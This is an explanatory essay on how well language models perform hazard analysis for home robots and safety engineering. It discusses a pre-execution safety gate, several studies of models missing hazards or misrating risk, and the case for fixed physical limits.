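The robot could also run a new hazard analysis whenever someone gives it an instruction. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, does this before the robot makes a plan. It checks for hazards including actions that are safe in themselves but have dangerous results, such as removing a safety barrier or leaving something where a person could trip over it. SafeGate also prompts the language model to list missing information about the user, and the robot asks a question if any of it is critical.

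This approach suits open-ended tasks because the analysis starts from the actual request and room. According to the paper, no hand-written library of templates can cover every hazard in a home, so SafeGate prompts the user to add missing ones.

The more dangerous failure is when the model misses a hazard. If nothing else prompts a question or a refusal, SafeGate authorises the task by default. The paper's definition of a safe command also covers only hazardous situations that are "identifiable". A fresh analysis therefore protects the child under the window only if the language model identifies the chair as a hazard.

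### How well language models draft hazard analyses

Safety engineers already use language models at design time, partly to save work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that a system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of such tools, counts 29 papers on FMEA and 16 on HARA.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) put 78 questions about a water heater to an early version of ChatGPT. It gave something useful in 64% of its answers and something wrong in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest version of the heater to about 36% for the most complex.

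Diemert and Weber told the model that there were no dangers beyond those they listed. In earlier trials without that statement, it suggested others, such as water freezing in the tank. A model may be most useful for suggestions like this, because an engineer can more easily reject a bad idea than think of a missing one.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o on an aircraft braking system. Of 50 unsafe control actions, reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. The score for loss scenarios looks too high, because 22 of them concerned hazards of other systems, such as a satellite that fails to collect data. The braking example also comes from the published STPA handbook, so the model may have seen the answers during training.

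Neither study measured what the models left out. *Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an essay that uses a smoke alarm as its main example, warns that a long, fluent list can create an "illusion of completeness". Asking for more hazards helps only partly. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) found that asking repeatedly produces more candidate answers but also more false ones, and that a single round of checking can discard correct answers.

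The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tries to prevent omissions by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. With models from five suppliers, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a model also writes the list of commands, so a command missing from that list gets no slots. Even if place(cup, low table) were listed, its four slots might be filled without any mention of a child.

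*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could look for omissions because it had experts' answers for 3,000 real car analyses, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it should not. It tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of these cases. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but the best score for describing how the accident would happen was 0.2 out of 1. In one case, the expert described a downhill road with another vehicle 33 m ahead, but one model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance.

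The models were also poor at rating risk. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, combines severity, exposure and controllability into a safety level. The best model scored 0.261 at assigning these levels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few simple rules without a language model scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

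For a home robot, the most worrying result is that the models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. That share rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step prompts also produced worse hazard scenarios in the ARGOS study, so a developer should not assume that longer reasoning makes an analysis safer.

These rates come from cars and may not hold for kitchens or newer models, but they give a sense of scale. Suppose a family makes 30 requests a day, one in 100 is hazardous, and the robot mistakenly judges 15% of the hazardous ones safe. It would approve about 16 hazardous requests a year. Running the analysis three times would help only if the model did not make the same omission each time.

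An engineer who uses a model at design time can delete five wrong rows out of 50 from the hazard analysis and add a row for the child. When the robot runs the model itself, nobody reviews the analysis before the arm moves. The manufacturer therefore needs fixed limits on properties the robot can measure, such as temperature and height, that apply even when the analysis lists no hazard.
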